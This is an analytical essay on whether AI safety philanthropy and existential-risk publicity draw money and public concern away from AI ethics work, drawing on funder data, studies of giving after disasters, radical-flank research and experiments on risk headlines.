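How the foundation organises its budget may matter more than its views about either field. It regards the economic effects of AI as part of resilience, but because they are so large, it is developing that work as a separate programme. Research on job losses would then be funded separately from tests for deceptive models, while work on children's use of chatbots would still share a budget with those tests because it remains within resilience.

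A different part of the OpenAI Foundation has already given money to community groups. *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million for 163 American nonprofits, following a fund of the same size in 2025. The recipients provide local services, arts and journalism, and they can use the grants to explore AI or decide against using it. A local newspaper might use its grant to investigate a city's software, which would be ethics work, or to transcribe interviews, which would not. Counting the full $100 million as ethics funding would therefore greatly exaggerate the field's income.

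The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023. According to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the money came from those companies, Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, and the Patrick J. McGovern and Packard foundations. Packard is also one of Humanity AI's ten founders, so at least one foundation behind the largest ethics pledge has also paid for safety research. This counts against a complete separation between safety and ethics funding, but the amount involved was small. The whole fund raised only a little over $10 million, and Packard contributed only part of that.

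Public funding is a more troubling case. In April 2025 NSF, which had run programmes for both fields, said it was ending awards that did not fit its priorities, including those on diversity, equity and inclusion and on misinformation. That policy made studies of biased algorithms vulnerable. By late 2026, NSF and the military research agency DARPA were inviting universities to apply to AI Forge, a programme offering one-year awards of about $1.5 million for research on interpretability, control, robustness and assurance.

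A change of government is a likelier cause of the ethics grants lost in 2025 than competition from AI safety, although a researcher who lost one and then saw the AI Forge announcement in 2026 could reasonably feel that safety had taken the money. The administration objected to equity research across all of NSF's subjects, most of which have nothing to do with AI, and would presumably have ended the grants even if nobody had proposed a safety programme. Supporting the fixed-pool model would require evidence that officials cut fairness research to make room for AI Forge, or that they would have restored it if AI Forge had not existed.

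### Wealth from AI companies

Most of the growth in safety funding comes from donors who cared about the subject before it was well known. Coefficient (formerly Open Philanthropy), Longview, the Swiss foundation Macroscopic and SFF all date from before 2020. Together they account for $1.36 billion, or 74%, of the total the bulletin expects for 2026. The OpenAI Foundation accounts for another 13%. The bulletin's compiler likewise observed that AI's growing prominence had not yet brought much money from people new to the cause.

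Some converts may be hard to identify. Longview mostly advises wealthy donors on grants, so a newly alarmed billionaire's gifts would appear under Longview's name. Converts might also give through newer funds. The Astralis Foundation pools money from more than a dozen donors and accepts none from major AI companies or their staff. The German technology investor Jan Beckers co-founded the organisation behind the GTR AI Safety Fund in 2023, the year of the extinction statement. Astralis, GTR and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which also began in 2023, expect to give about $150 million in 2026, or 8% of the total. Some of that surely comes from people who were already concerned.

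A more likely source of growth is the value of AI companies. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, went public in November 2026. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reported that the listing valued it at a record $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth $75 billion at that price, into a public benefit fund.

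Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. According to Pollard, Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their stake to a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally. A New York Times article quoted in Jacobine's *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (2026) estimated that the investment would be worth billions. It also reported that he feared AI was advancing too fast for society to control. He said he had invested to promote safety.

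It is easy to mistake a richer donor for a more worried one. What a donor gives to safety depends on three quantities:

gifts to safety = wealth × fraction given away each year × fraction of gifts that goes to safety

Suppose a donor has $10 billion, gives away 4% a year and sends half of that to safety groups, which receive $200 million. If the donor's AI shares then double the fortune to $20 billion, safety groups receive $400 million, although the donor is no more worried than before. If the fortune had instead stayed the same and frightening headlines had persuaded the donor to send three-quarters of the gifts to safety groups, they would have received $300 million. Salience affects the percentage of wealth given away and the share of gifts that goes to safety, while a share price affects the donor's wealth. A list of grants to safety groups shows only the combined result, so readers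 can't tell from it which of these changed.

Coefficient directed more than $1 billion across all causes in 2025, so the $409 million in listed grants was at most about 41% of its total giving. If wealth alone explains the plan to give $1 billion in 2026, the total should rise to about $2.4 billion, with the other causes growing just as fast. If the total is lower, Coefficient's staff have shifted money towards catastrophic risks, perhaps because AI is advancing faster than they expected or because the public has become more alarmed. Other parts of the budget do show signs of growth. In July 2026 Coefficient raised its commitment to GiveWell, which recommends charities in global health and poverty, to $1 billion. This comparison of totals is rough because the plan may include grants that the public database omits.

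Coefficient planned its 2026 grants before Anthropic's listing, and many Anthropic employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until the spring of 2027, so the listing itself cannot have paid for much in 2026. The prospect of the listing may still have increased spending that year, because a funder that expects wealthy new donors to arrive soon has less reason to save. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said that the organisation might grow a lot, partly because it wanted to spend faster in response to such trends.

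The $40 billion a year that Berger expects from AI wealth is, as Stan explains, a modelled figure for all American philanthropy, so AI safety would get only part of it. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe reached a similar figure of at least $37 billion. Charities working on extreme poverty and wild animal welfare are also preparing for the money. By default, Coefficient and Good Ventures now donate their stakes in the AI and biosecurity companies they back to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for malaria nets, so that financial interests do not influence their policy work. Srinivasan had worried that fear of a robot apocalypse would draw money away from nets, but Coefficient shares that fear and is helping to fund them.

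Anthropic's public benefit fund might also help AI ethics. Olson reports that the company will continue its safety research internally and wants the fund to support other kinds of giving. The company mentioned AI's effects on the labour market, to which it has already committed $200 million. If the fund paid for research on job losses or help for displaced workers, people with close ties to AI safety would be supporting work on a present harm. But they would have the money mainly because investors value AI highly, rather than because the public fears extinction. The company has not said what the fund will do, and the fund could shrink before it spends anything.

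That risk affects much of AI safety's funding. Chen (2026) suspects that Tallinn, Moskovitz, AI company employees and the OpenAI Foundation depend heavily on AI investments. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, he asked how likely it was that the leading AI companies would lose something like 80% of their value within two years. A commenter cited an estimate of 10% from Claude and would have guessed higher.

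A crash in AI share prices could provide a useful test. If prices collapsed for financial reasons while people remained just as worried about extinction, safety grants would fall. In the fixed-pool model, ethics groups should then regain money that had been going to safety, at least from shared funders, but in the separate-funders model they would gain nothing. Such a crash would probably also lower other share prices and shrink Ford's and MacArthur's endowments, so ethics grants might fall for that reason alone.

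### How the record fits the three models

AI safety does not appear to have taken large sums away from AI ethics. The main foundations that fund AI ethics made a joint pledge in 2023, the year of the statement on extinction risk from AI, and a larger one in 2025. No large donor is known to have stopped funding ethics in order to fund safety. Ethics may have lost smaller amounts, but most safety funding comes from people who were unlikely to fund ethics work anyway.

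The separate-funders model fits best up to 2025. The two fields still had different main donors. Even SFF's Fairness Track gave ethics very little, and Packard's support for a safety fund was a small exception.

The model may fit less well from now on. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's fund could each give more in a year than all of today's ethics foundations combined, and both could support either field. If they do, decisions about a few budgets could matter more to ethics groups than anything that happened in 2023. They could increase ethics funding enormously, but ethics groups that came to rely on them could also lose money to safety, which was hardly possible before.

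The expanding-pie model has the least direct support. Ethics pledges grew after the risk of extinction from AI became front-page news, but chatbots in schools and fears about jobs explain the growth at least as well. Even safety donors did not respond quickly. SFF organised $33 million in grants in 2023, $41 million in 2024 and $35 million in 2025, and its total grew sharply only when Moskovitz joined. Public attention seems to have only a weak influence on donors who were already convinced.

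We can't tell from these figures which field grew faster, because the safety figures mostly count grants and the ethics figures mostly count pledges. We also can't calculate each field's share of a common total, since much of the OpenAI Foundation's spending fits neither field and some of Coefficient's catastrophic-risk grants have nothing to do with AI. The most informative test would be whether ethics groups that relied on shared funders did worse than other ethics groups, but this would require each group's income by donor from before 2023.

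Researchers could reconstruct part of that history from the public tax returns in which American private foundations must list the grants they pay each year. Those returns could show most of what Ford or MacArthur has paid to each ethics group since 2019. The returns for 2026 will not appear until 2027 at the earliest, and they will not cover some of the largest new donors. Anthropic plans to set up its fund as a limited liability company, which can give to charities or directly to people but does not have to publish a list of its grants.

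## Whether donations grow or only move: evidence from other causes

AI grant records cannot show what ethics groups would have received if safety had stayed obscure. Economists who study other charities have come closer to answering such questions, because an earthquake or a tornado makes one cause urgent at a time nobody chose. Donations in ordinary weeks, or in places far from the disaster, give a fair idea of what people would have donated without the disaster.

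*The Altruism Budget* (Gee and Meer, 2019) asks whether that budget is fixed, defining it as everything people give, including money, time, goods and blood, whatever their motives. In 2014, donations to the ALS Association, an American medical charity, rose by over 200% during a viral campaign called the Ice Bucket Challenge. Total American giving stayed at about 2% of GDP between 2012 and 2017, but one medical charity is too small to change a national total noticeably, so the ratio would have looked the same whether or not other charities lost donations.

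### Real increases, shifts between causes and shifts in time

Suppose a household gives £30 a month to a cancer charity, and in March it also gives £30 to an earthquake appeal. If the cancer charity still gets its £30 every month, the household's total giving has increased. If the household skips its March payment to the cancer charity and never makes it up, the money has only moved from one cause to the other.

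A shift in time is harder to spot. The appeal might put the household in a generous mood, so that it pays the cancer charity's April donation early. The household then gives £90 in March and nothing in April. Anyone who looked only at March would conclude that the earthquake had doubled the cancer charity's income. Over the two months, the cancer charity receives its usual £60, and only the £30 for the earthquake is new. The same would happen to an AI ethics group if a foundation reacted to the headlines of 2023 by approving the group's 2024 grant early.

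### Giving after disasters

Scharf, Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm (2017), in *Lift and Shift*, had unusually good data for telling these cases apart. They used the records of 107,559 people with accounts at the Charities Aid Foundation, which holds money people have set aside for charity. These people made 4.5 million donations to more than 80,000 charities between June 2009 and July 2014. In the same period, the Disasters Emergency Committee, which represents 13 large British relief charities, launched six national appeals. Scharf and colleagues compared donations in the 20 weeks after each appeal with donations in ordinary weeks, allowing for the season, public holidays and the long-term trend.

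| Period after the appeal | Gifts to the committee and its 13 charities | Gifts to all other charities |
|---|---|---|
| First five weeks | +381% | +10% |
| Second five weeks | +54% | Below normal |
| Third five weeks | +12% | Close to normal |
| Fourth five weeks | Normal | Normal |
| All 20 weeks | +71% | Almost no change |

Total giving was almost 7% higher over the 20 weeks, so the appeals produced a real increase. Donations to the other charities only shifted in time, because the early gains disappeared in the following weeks. If the relief charities had taken all their extra money from the others, the others would have lost about 4.5%, which Scharf and colleagues could rule out. Their 2022 published version shows the same pattern.

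The early gains for other charities came entirely from people who gave to the disaster appeals at some point. The 38% of account holders who never gave to the appeals gave no more than usual to any charity. This fits poorly with one version of the expanding-pie model, in which publicity about one danger makes people more concerned in general. If AI donors behaved the same way, someone who gave to a safety group after the extinction statement might also have given to an ethics group that month, then given it less later in the year. Someone who only read the headlines would have given nothing extra to either.

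Total donations grew, but health charities received about 5% less than normal over the 20 weeks. Scharf and colleagues examined health and five other categories separately, so this drop could be a chance result.

Unlike disaster appeals, AI campaigns usually concern a continuing problem. In this respect, Britain's big annual telethons, Children in Need and Comic Relief, are a better comparison. Donations to other charities rose in the weeks after a telethon, and Scharf and colleagues found no later fall. However, each telethon is held at about the same time of year, which makes its effect harder to separate from seasonal changes in giving.

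*Is the Supply of Charitable Donations Fixed?* (Deryugina and Marx, 2020) found a real increase in donations in the United States too. The study used tax records from almost 27,000 postal areas to examine the 327 tornadoes that killed at least one person between 2002 and 2017. It focused on people who lived in the same state as a tornado but more than 20 miles from its path, since people closer to it might have lost their homes or helped in person. For each death, these residents gave an extra $2.21 million to charity. The number of deaths mainly measures how destructive the tornado was, since each additional death went with about $18.5 million more property damage.

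The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of $1.09 million and a 95% confidence interval from just above zero to about $4.3 million. But it measures the change in people's total giving, so it already accounts for any cuts to other causes. If donors had only moved money between charities, the change would have been zero.

Deryugina and Marx also found no significant loss of income among charities near these donors. In an earlier draft, they ruled out substitution rates above 16%, but they did not repeat that limit in the later version. They could not follow gifts to charities in other states, so some national organisations may have lost money even though total giving rose.

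### Gifts that charity records leave out

Neither study counted political donations. *Are Political and Charitable Giving Substitutes?*, by Yildirim, Simonov and colleagues, compared gifts to the American Red Cross with gifts to political campaigns. In the six weeks after a foreign disaster, Red Cross donations rose by 34.9% and political donations fell by 18.8%. In the paper's laboratory experiment, people who read about the importance of charity gave more to charities and less to politics.

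These percentages are of different totals, so they do not show how many dollars politics lost for each dollar the Red Cross gained. British donors gave to other charities earlier than they otherwise would have, then gave less afterwards. Six weeks is also a short period, and American donors may have postponed their political gifts until the disaster was out of the news.

An increase in charitable giving can come partly from money that charity researchers do not count. This matters for AI because some donors now support political committees as well as research groups. If a donor moved $5 million from a committee to a safety charity, grant records would show $5 million of new money for AI safety, even though the donor's total giving had not changed.

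### How donors can treat causes as rivals and still give more to both

To explain the British results, Scharf and colleagues built a model around "warm glow", the satisfaction people get from their own giving. In the model, an appeal increases the satisfaction that a donor gets from each pound given to disaster relief. This usually has two effects: donors give more in total, and relief receives a larger share. If total giving is d and relief's share is φ, the other charities receive

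r = (1 − φ) × d

As with a shared AI funder, the other charities gain only if the total grows by a larger factor than their share shrinks. The model adds an explanation of when that happens. Let σ measure how readily donors replace the satisfaction of giving to one cause with the satisfaction of giving to another. The causes are substitutes in donors' minds if σ is above 1. Let ε be the percentage by which donors increase the warm glow they buy when its price falls by 1%. If relief donations then become 1% more satisfying, Scharf and colleagues' equations imply that

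percentage change in gifts to other charities ≈ φ × (ε − σ)

Suppose relief starts with 20% of donations and ε is 3. If σ is 2, donors regard the causes as substitutes, yet gifts to the other charities rise by 0.2%, because total giving grows by more than their share of it shrinks. If σ is 4, gifts to the other charities fall by 0.2%.

In the fixed-pool model, ε is 1, so total giving cannot grow and any σ above 1 takes money from the other charities. So rising income at both safety and ethics groups doesn't show that donors see the two fields as complements. Donors might see them as rivals but be giving more for now. If safety's appeals later stopped bringing in new money, ethics groups could start losing income to safety groups.

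Scharf and colleagues think British donors treat disaster relief and other causes as substitutes. Gifts to other charities rose and later fell, a pattern their model can produce only if donors substitute both between causes and over time. These charities avoided a net loss because the disaster appeals drew enough new money.

### How fixed the altruism budget is

In a survey that Deryugina and Marx cite, nearly 80% of American households said that giving to disasters did not affect their other giving. People may be reluctant to admit that they cut a regular donation, so experiments are more useful. Gee and Meer reviewed the experiments and found that the results depended on how the charities competed. In one laboratory study, adding charities to the list raised total giving, although each charity received somewhat less. Offering to match donations to some of the charities moved money towards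 them without raising the total.

Matching worked differently outside the laboratory. On DonorsChoose, a website where people pay for school projects, a matching grant brought more money to one project without reducing gifts to similar ones. An agency that accepts a matching offer for AI safety research might still behave like the laboratory subjects and fund its share with money it would have given to AI ethics.

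Gee and Meer judged the evidence on competition between causes "decidedly mixed". They thought the evidence on timing was clearer, since most studies found that people who gave more now did not give less later. They counted *Lift and Shift* among these studies, which is right for the relief charities, whose income never fell below normal. But the other charities later lost what they had gained early.

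Donating to one cause may reduce volunteering for another, even when it doesn't reduce other donations. People who give more money also tend to give more time, but that may only be because some people are more generous than others. When researchers changed the incentives in laboratory experiments, people tended to give less time when they gave more money, and vice versa. An engineer who starts donating to a safety group might therefore spend fewer evenings helping an ethics group test a benefits system, even if the ethics group loses no money.

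### From households to foundations

Most of this evidence is about individual donors, but AI safety and AI ethics depend mainly on foundations and very rich donors. More than half of the British account holders were among the top tenth of donors in the country, but half of them gave £450 a year or less. The American tax records covered about 84% of the money individuals gave, including gifts from wealthy people, but not decisions by foundation trustees.

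A household can pay for an unexpected donation by spending less on itself. The nearest equivalent for a foundation is to take more out of its endowment. Trustees can vote to do this, as MacArthur's recently did, but they may make up for it by giving less afterwards. MacArthur announced its increase for the years to 2028, so whether it raises total giving or only moves it earlier will depend on what the trustees do from 2029 on.

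Foundations may also care more than households about what other donors are doing. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff describe how safety funders value a grant to a researcher, Alice, by how much it adds to the progress that would have happened anyway. If ten other teams are working on the same problem, her grant may add very little. A household, however, can get a warm glow from donating even if somebody else would have paid.

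This kind of reasoning can lead one donor's grant to crowd out another's. Suppose a safety funder plans to pay $2 million for a study of how language models make decisions, but learns that an ethics foundation will pay for it. The safety funder withdraws and spends the $2 million on another safety project. The ethics foundation has less left for its other grantees, and AI safety has gained a project. Studies of household giving would not reveal this effect, because it depends on funders knowing each other's plans.

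Campos and Schiff also compare AI safety with the climate and animal welfare movements. Their campaigners presented these causes early on as social problems, which gave ordinary people something to do, such as eating less meat or joining a protest. AI safety's founders presented theirs mainly as a technical problem for researchers. As a result, the field had no mass movement when Campos and Schiff wrote, and it relied on a few wealthy donors. Campos and Schiff cite the scandal around the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried as an example of the danger of relying on so few donors.

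Their comparison is qualitative and includes no budgets for the climate or animal causes. But it suggests that the household studies apply reasonably well to an animal charity with thousands of small donors and poorly to a safety laboratory with one large funder. If campaigns such as the Future of Life Institute's advertisements bring in many small donors, the household studies will become more relevant to AI.

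Campos and Schiff write that safety and ethics researchers came to resent each other partly because they were competing for attention and funding, but neither of their two examples involves a grant. In one, ethics researchers criticised Hinton for leaving Google over safety concerns in 2023 when he had not reacted the same way to Gebru's forced departure two years earlier. In the other, Gebru and her colleagues criticised the pause letter. Both disputes were about whose warnings deserved support, so they are better evidence of rivalry over status than of competition for money.

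### When radicals help moderates

One group's prominence can also affect another's income within a social movement. Activists who make extreme demands or use extreme tactics can change how outsiders treat the movement's moderates. Herbert Haines named this the "radical flank effect" in a 1984 study of the American civil rights movement. The effect is positive if the radicals make the moderates seem reasonable to support, and negative if they discredit the whole movement.

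Haines tested the idea in *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream* (1988) by examining the outside income of seven civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970, from sources such as foundations, churches, companies, individuals and government. He ranked the organisations from the National Urban League, the most moderate, to the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC), the most radical. Morgan summarises the results in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (1990). The moderates' outside income generally rose from 1957, and the movement's total income grew dramatically in the 1960s. After 1965, income fell at SNCC and at the Congress of Racial Equality, the next most radical group. Haines concluded that the radicals had helped to increase the moderates' income.

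This is what we would expect if frightened white donors turned to the moderates, but the evidence is weak. Haines had to estimate or leave blank 46% of the income figures. He also attributed part of the moderates' appeal to fear of the Black Panthers and the Black Muslims, but Morgan points out that he did not include either group's income. And growing public support for civil rights could have raised the moderates' income whatever the radicals did, just as ChatGPT could have raised funding for both AI fields.

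Foundation records from the period are consistent with Haines's account but don't confirm it. In the late 1960s the Ford Foundation preferred to support established organisations working in education and law, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center. Its largest grants went to the National Urban League and the NAACP, the two most moderate groups on Haines's list. Ford might have chosen them because radicals had alarmed its staff, or because it would have preferred organisations with lawyers and a long record anyway. This case is in one way more relevant to AI than the disaster studies, because the donor was a large foundation with a strategy. Ford is also one of the main funders of AI ethics today.

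Researchers have found both positive and negative radical flank effects in other movements, and Campos and Schiff say the subject is still much debated. *Harmony in Discord* (Rooney 2024), a bachelor's thesis on the civil rights movement, lists five conditions that are supposed to decide the outcome. The movement must be divided, and outsiders must notice the division. The effect is then more likely to be positive if the moderates clearly distance themselves from the radicals, if the government or companies under pressure feel vulnerable, and if the moderates' demands are easy to meet.

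The radical flank effect is more likely to operate within AI safety or within AI ethics than between them. Outsiders have noticed that the two fields are divided, but neither field's demands are a milder version of the other's. If protesters demanded an end to the training of more powerful models, a worried company might offer to let outsiders test its models first, which would please moderate safety groups. The company would have no particular reason to raise the pay of the workers who label its data, since that would not satisfy people who fear extinction. Within AI ethics, the effect could operate between groups that want to ban facial recognition and groups that want to audit it.

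Ethics groups could still benefit where the two fields' demands overlap. A legislator facing calls for a halt might see a law requiring published documentation as a modest compromise, and ethics groups have wanted such documentation for years. One field could also hurt the other, as in Mowshowitz's account of Washington, where officials' dislike of AI ethics made them unwilling to listen to people worried about extinction.

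## Whether worry about one AI risk displaces worry about another

Mowshowitz expects people who are alarmed about extinction to worry just as much about AI's other risks, while some versions of the distraction argument depend on the claim that this alarm makes the public care less about bias and other present harms. Researchers can test this directly by showing people frightening headlines about extinction and then asking what they think of AI's other risks.

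### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, describe three such experiments with 10,800 participants in total. In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with the opening lines of the articles, about AI's existential risks. A second group read the same number about its immediate risks, a third read about its benefits, and a fourth read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the three sets would differ only in topic.

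In Study 1 (February 2024), 3,000 Americans rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, various problems. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that this measure, which they call capability, might confuse how probable a harm is with how bad it would be. In Study 2 (May), they asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons two separate questions: how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. Study 3 (June) used all three measures with 4,800 Americans.

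The table shows how the existential headlines changed people's ratings, in points on the scale.

| What people rated | Study and scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Under 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harms | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
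| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | Study 2, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | Study 2, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

P is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four would pass that threshold by chance alone, so they adjusted the values upwards.

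The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe. Six of the seven estimates for immediate harms are also positive, although only the one from Study 1 is clearly different from zero after the adjustment. In that study, reading about extinction raised the rating for immediate harms about two-thirds as much as the rating for existential risks. This is what Alexander and Mowshowitz would expect. It is also weak evidence against the idea that hearing how powerful AI may become stops people believing that today's systems do damage. However, the immediate harms included misinformation and job losses, which more powerful AI could make worse. An average of them all might hide a fall in concern about crude software that wrongly cuts someone's benefits.

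The impact result in Study 2 doesn't fit well with the paper's title. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, with an adjusted P value of 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. A contrast effect could explain this, since a biased hiring tool may seem trivial to someone who has just read about the end of humanity. But a contrast effect should also have lowered the ratings in Study 3, where the estimate was slightly positive. The unadjusted P value of 0.45 in Study 3 implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as the one in Study 2 is unlikely among those participants.

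The difference between the two estimates may be due to chance, but the studies also differed in ways that could matter. Half the participants in Study 2 were British, and each participant rated one randomly chosen harm of each kind, whereas those in Study 3 rated all of them. A simple average of the two estimates is about −0.16 on a ten-point scale. Even if that drop is real, it is far too small to suggest that the public is forgetting about present harms.

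A more serious limitation is that everyone in these experiments, including the group that read nothing, had already been exposed to the headlines of 2023. Hoes and Gilardi measured how five more headlines affected people a few minutes later, but could not measure the effect of a year of such coverage. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes stated the conclusion more carefully than the paper's title does, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

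Friedrich's smaller survey of students also found no displacement. When Friedrich made AI safety more salient to the students, they expressed more support for solving AI ethics problems. Students who worried more about one field's risks also tended to worry more about the other's. That correlation could just reflect each student's general anxiety or interest in AI, so the experimental result is more useful. Students may be unusually open to both kinds of concern, though.

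Nobody seems to have repeated Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, still relies on them to discuss distraction. It treats their result as evidence against a simple effect on individuals, but as leaving open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

### Why a rating can hide a change of priorities

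When people rate each risk separately, they can raise one rating without lowering another. Suppose a reader rates her worry about bias at 8 out of 10 and about extinction at 7, then raises extinction to 9 after seeing the headlines. A survey would record no displacement, because her rating for bias is still 8. But bias is now her second concern instead of her first, and if she donates only to her top concern, an ethics group has lost a donor.

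A ranking question would catch this, because people have to put one risk above another. But it would also show displacement when someone becomes more worried about both risks, since extinction can't move up a place unless something else moves down. Ratings and rankings differ in the same way as the amount of funding a field receives and its share of the total.

Hoes and Gilardi also asked for rankings, by impact in Study 1 and by both impact and likelihood in Study 2, but dropped them from Study 3. The results presented in the article are ratings, including the evidence that immediate harms remained people's top priorities. That conclusion probably holds for capability and likelihood, because people rated immediate harms well above existential risks to begin with, and a rise of 0.3 points would seldom reverse the order. For impact, the two started roughly level, so even a small change could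 have reversed the order for many people.

Experts also rank risks differently when they have to choose among them than when they rate severity. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts picked the three risks out of 24 that concerned them most for the years to 2030. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use came eighth by this measure but only 20th by severity. The two rankings are not fully comparable, because everyone chose a top three but experts rated severity only for risks within their own expertise. The choices did not split neatly between AI safety and AI ethics. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, followed by the centralisation of power and disinformation. Dangerous capabilities, the item closest to AI safety's traditional worries, tied for fourth at 21.6% with the loss of a shared sense of reality.

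### What people searched for in 2023

Experiments measure the effect of headlines in a controlled setting, whereas Grunewald studied Google searches during the actual surge of publicity in spring 2023. ChatGPT and GPT-4 prompted searches about both fields, so he had to separate the effect of interest in existential risk from the effect of interest in AI as a whole.

He did this by assuming a causal diagram. In the diagram, interest in AI generally affects both interest in existential risk and interest in an ethics topic, such as algorithmic bias. Interest in existential risk may also affect the ethics topic directly. Other, unobserved influences act on each of the three, and Grunewald assumed that these were independent of one another. If so, a regression can estimate the direct effect, *a*:

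interest in the topic = *a* × interest in existential risk + *b* × interest in AI generally + other influences

He applied this to searches since January 2022 for 14 topics, people and organisations. The table shows five. Both columns of results are in standard deviations, a measure of how much interest in that topic usually varies. An increase of 0.3 would take a topic from an average day to one busier than about 62% of days.

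| Search topic | Estimated effect of interest in existential risk (95% interval) | Change after the surge |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | −0.3 (−0.44 to −0.10) | +1.3 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 (−0.24 to −0.02) | +1.0 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 (−0.03 to +0.39) | +0.5 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 (+0.06 to +0.49) | +0.3 |
| Emily Bender, a linguist and critic of AI hype | +0.4 (+0.20 to +0.59) | −0.1 |

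Two topics apparently lost searches to existential risk and two gained them. The other nine showed no clear effect, since their intervals included zero. Copyright is a poor test, as Grunewald acknowledged, because people look it up for many reasons unrelated to AI. The small negative figure for "AI ethics" looks more relevant, but an estimate of that size may mean very little. Grunewald also ran the model on five prominent AI safety researchers, who should all have gained from interest in their own subject, and it gave −0.1 for one of them, Paul Christiano.

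The two columns can have opposite signs. Searches for "AI ethics" rose by one standard deviation after the surge, even though, by the model's estimate, attention to existential risk reduced them slightly.

Grunewald admits that the model is not accurate, because it probably leaves out other causes. It accounts for general interest in AI, but not for events that draw people to both fields. If a televised hearing covered both extinction and bias, searches for both would rise, and the model would wrongly indicate that interest in one had increased interest in the other. The result for Bender may have a similar explanation. She was among the critics who answered the pause letter, so many people probably looked her up because of the dispute. They may have learned about exploited data workers, or only that some academics disagreed with Elon Musk.

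Grunewald also counted the Twitter followers of people who work on AI's present harms. These people gained followers at least as fast during and after the surge as before it, and Whittaker, Narayanan and Bender each had a sudden jump. This is weak evidence about a fixed pool of attention, because someone can follow both Bender and Yudkowsky but spend all their time reading one of them.

### Worry and attention during the pandemic

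Psychology has its own fixed-pool model, the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, which holds that people have a limited capacity for worry, so a new threat makes them less worried about old ones. The rival hypothesis, affect generalisation, holds that worry about one threat makes people more worried about others. Early evidence for the finite pool was weak. Ekinci and Van Lange (2023) note in *Lost in between crises* that only one experiment had tested it directly, with 14 participants. In that experiment, farmers who saw a drought forecast became less worried about other risks.

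COVID-19 provided a far bigger test, because it was a frightening new threat that arrived suddenly and independently of older ones such as climate change. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, tracked several threats in the United States, Italy and China through surveys, Twitter and the news. As people paid more attention to COVID-19 and worried more about it, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry less about climate change. The two worries tended to rise together, and people's belief that the threats were connected only partly explained this. Sisco and colleagues concluded that there may be a finite pool of attention, but found little evidence for a finite pool of worry.

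Concern about climate change fell little in Britain during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* (Evensen, Whitmarsh et al., 2021) reports surveys of the same 1,858 people in April 2019 and June 2020. Answers to three of four questions about how serious climate change was did not change significantly. On the fourth, about the threat to respondents and their families, the average fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. After three months of lockdown, 55% thought climate change was the bigger threat to the future of the world, and 33% thought COVID-19 was.

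Evensen and colleagues examined about 124 million tweets from the UK. The share containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% between March and August 2020. Tweets containing "covid" made up 1.511%.

Climate change's share of tweets fell by 0.081 percentage points, about a twentieth of what "covid" gained, so nearly all of the pandemic's attention came from elsewhere. But climate change lost 56% of its tweets, when it would have lost only about 1.5% if every subject had shrunk in proportion. Counting other words for the pandemic and allowing for the climate protests and wildfires of 2019 would each narrow that gap. Still, a small subject can lose much of its attention to a big new one while supplying very little of the new one's total. AI ethics could likewise lose much of its coverage during a wave of headlines about extinction,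 even if most of the newspaper space for them comes from sport and politics.

In two preregistered experiments, Ekinci and Van Lange tested whether worry about one crisis affects people's willingness to act on another. In the first, 402 British adults read about either COVID-19 or the history of doors. Those who read about the pandemic became more anxious, but they were neither more nor less willing to help the environment. The second experiment had the same result for helping refugees. People who felt personally closer to the pandemic seemed somewhat more willing to act on the other crises, which would fit affect generalisation, but that result came from an exploratory analysis.

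Worry about climate change may have been unusually hard to displace. Evensen and colleagues suggest that it had become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry, though earlier studies found that concern about it fell during the 2008 recession. Worry about biased algorithms is much newer and might be less stable.

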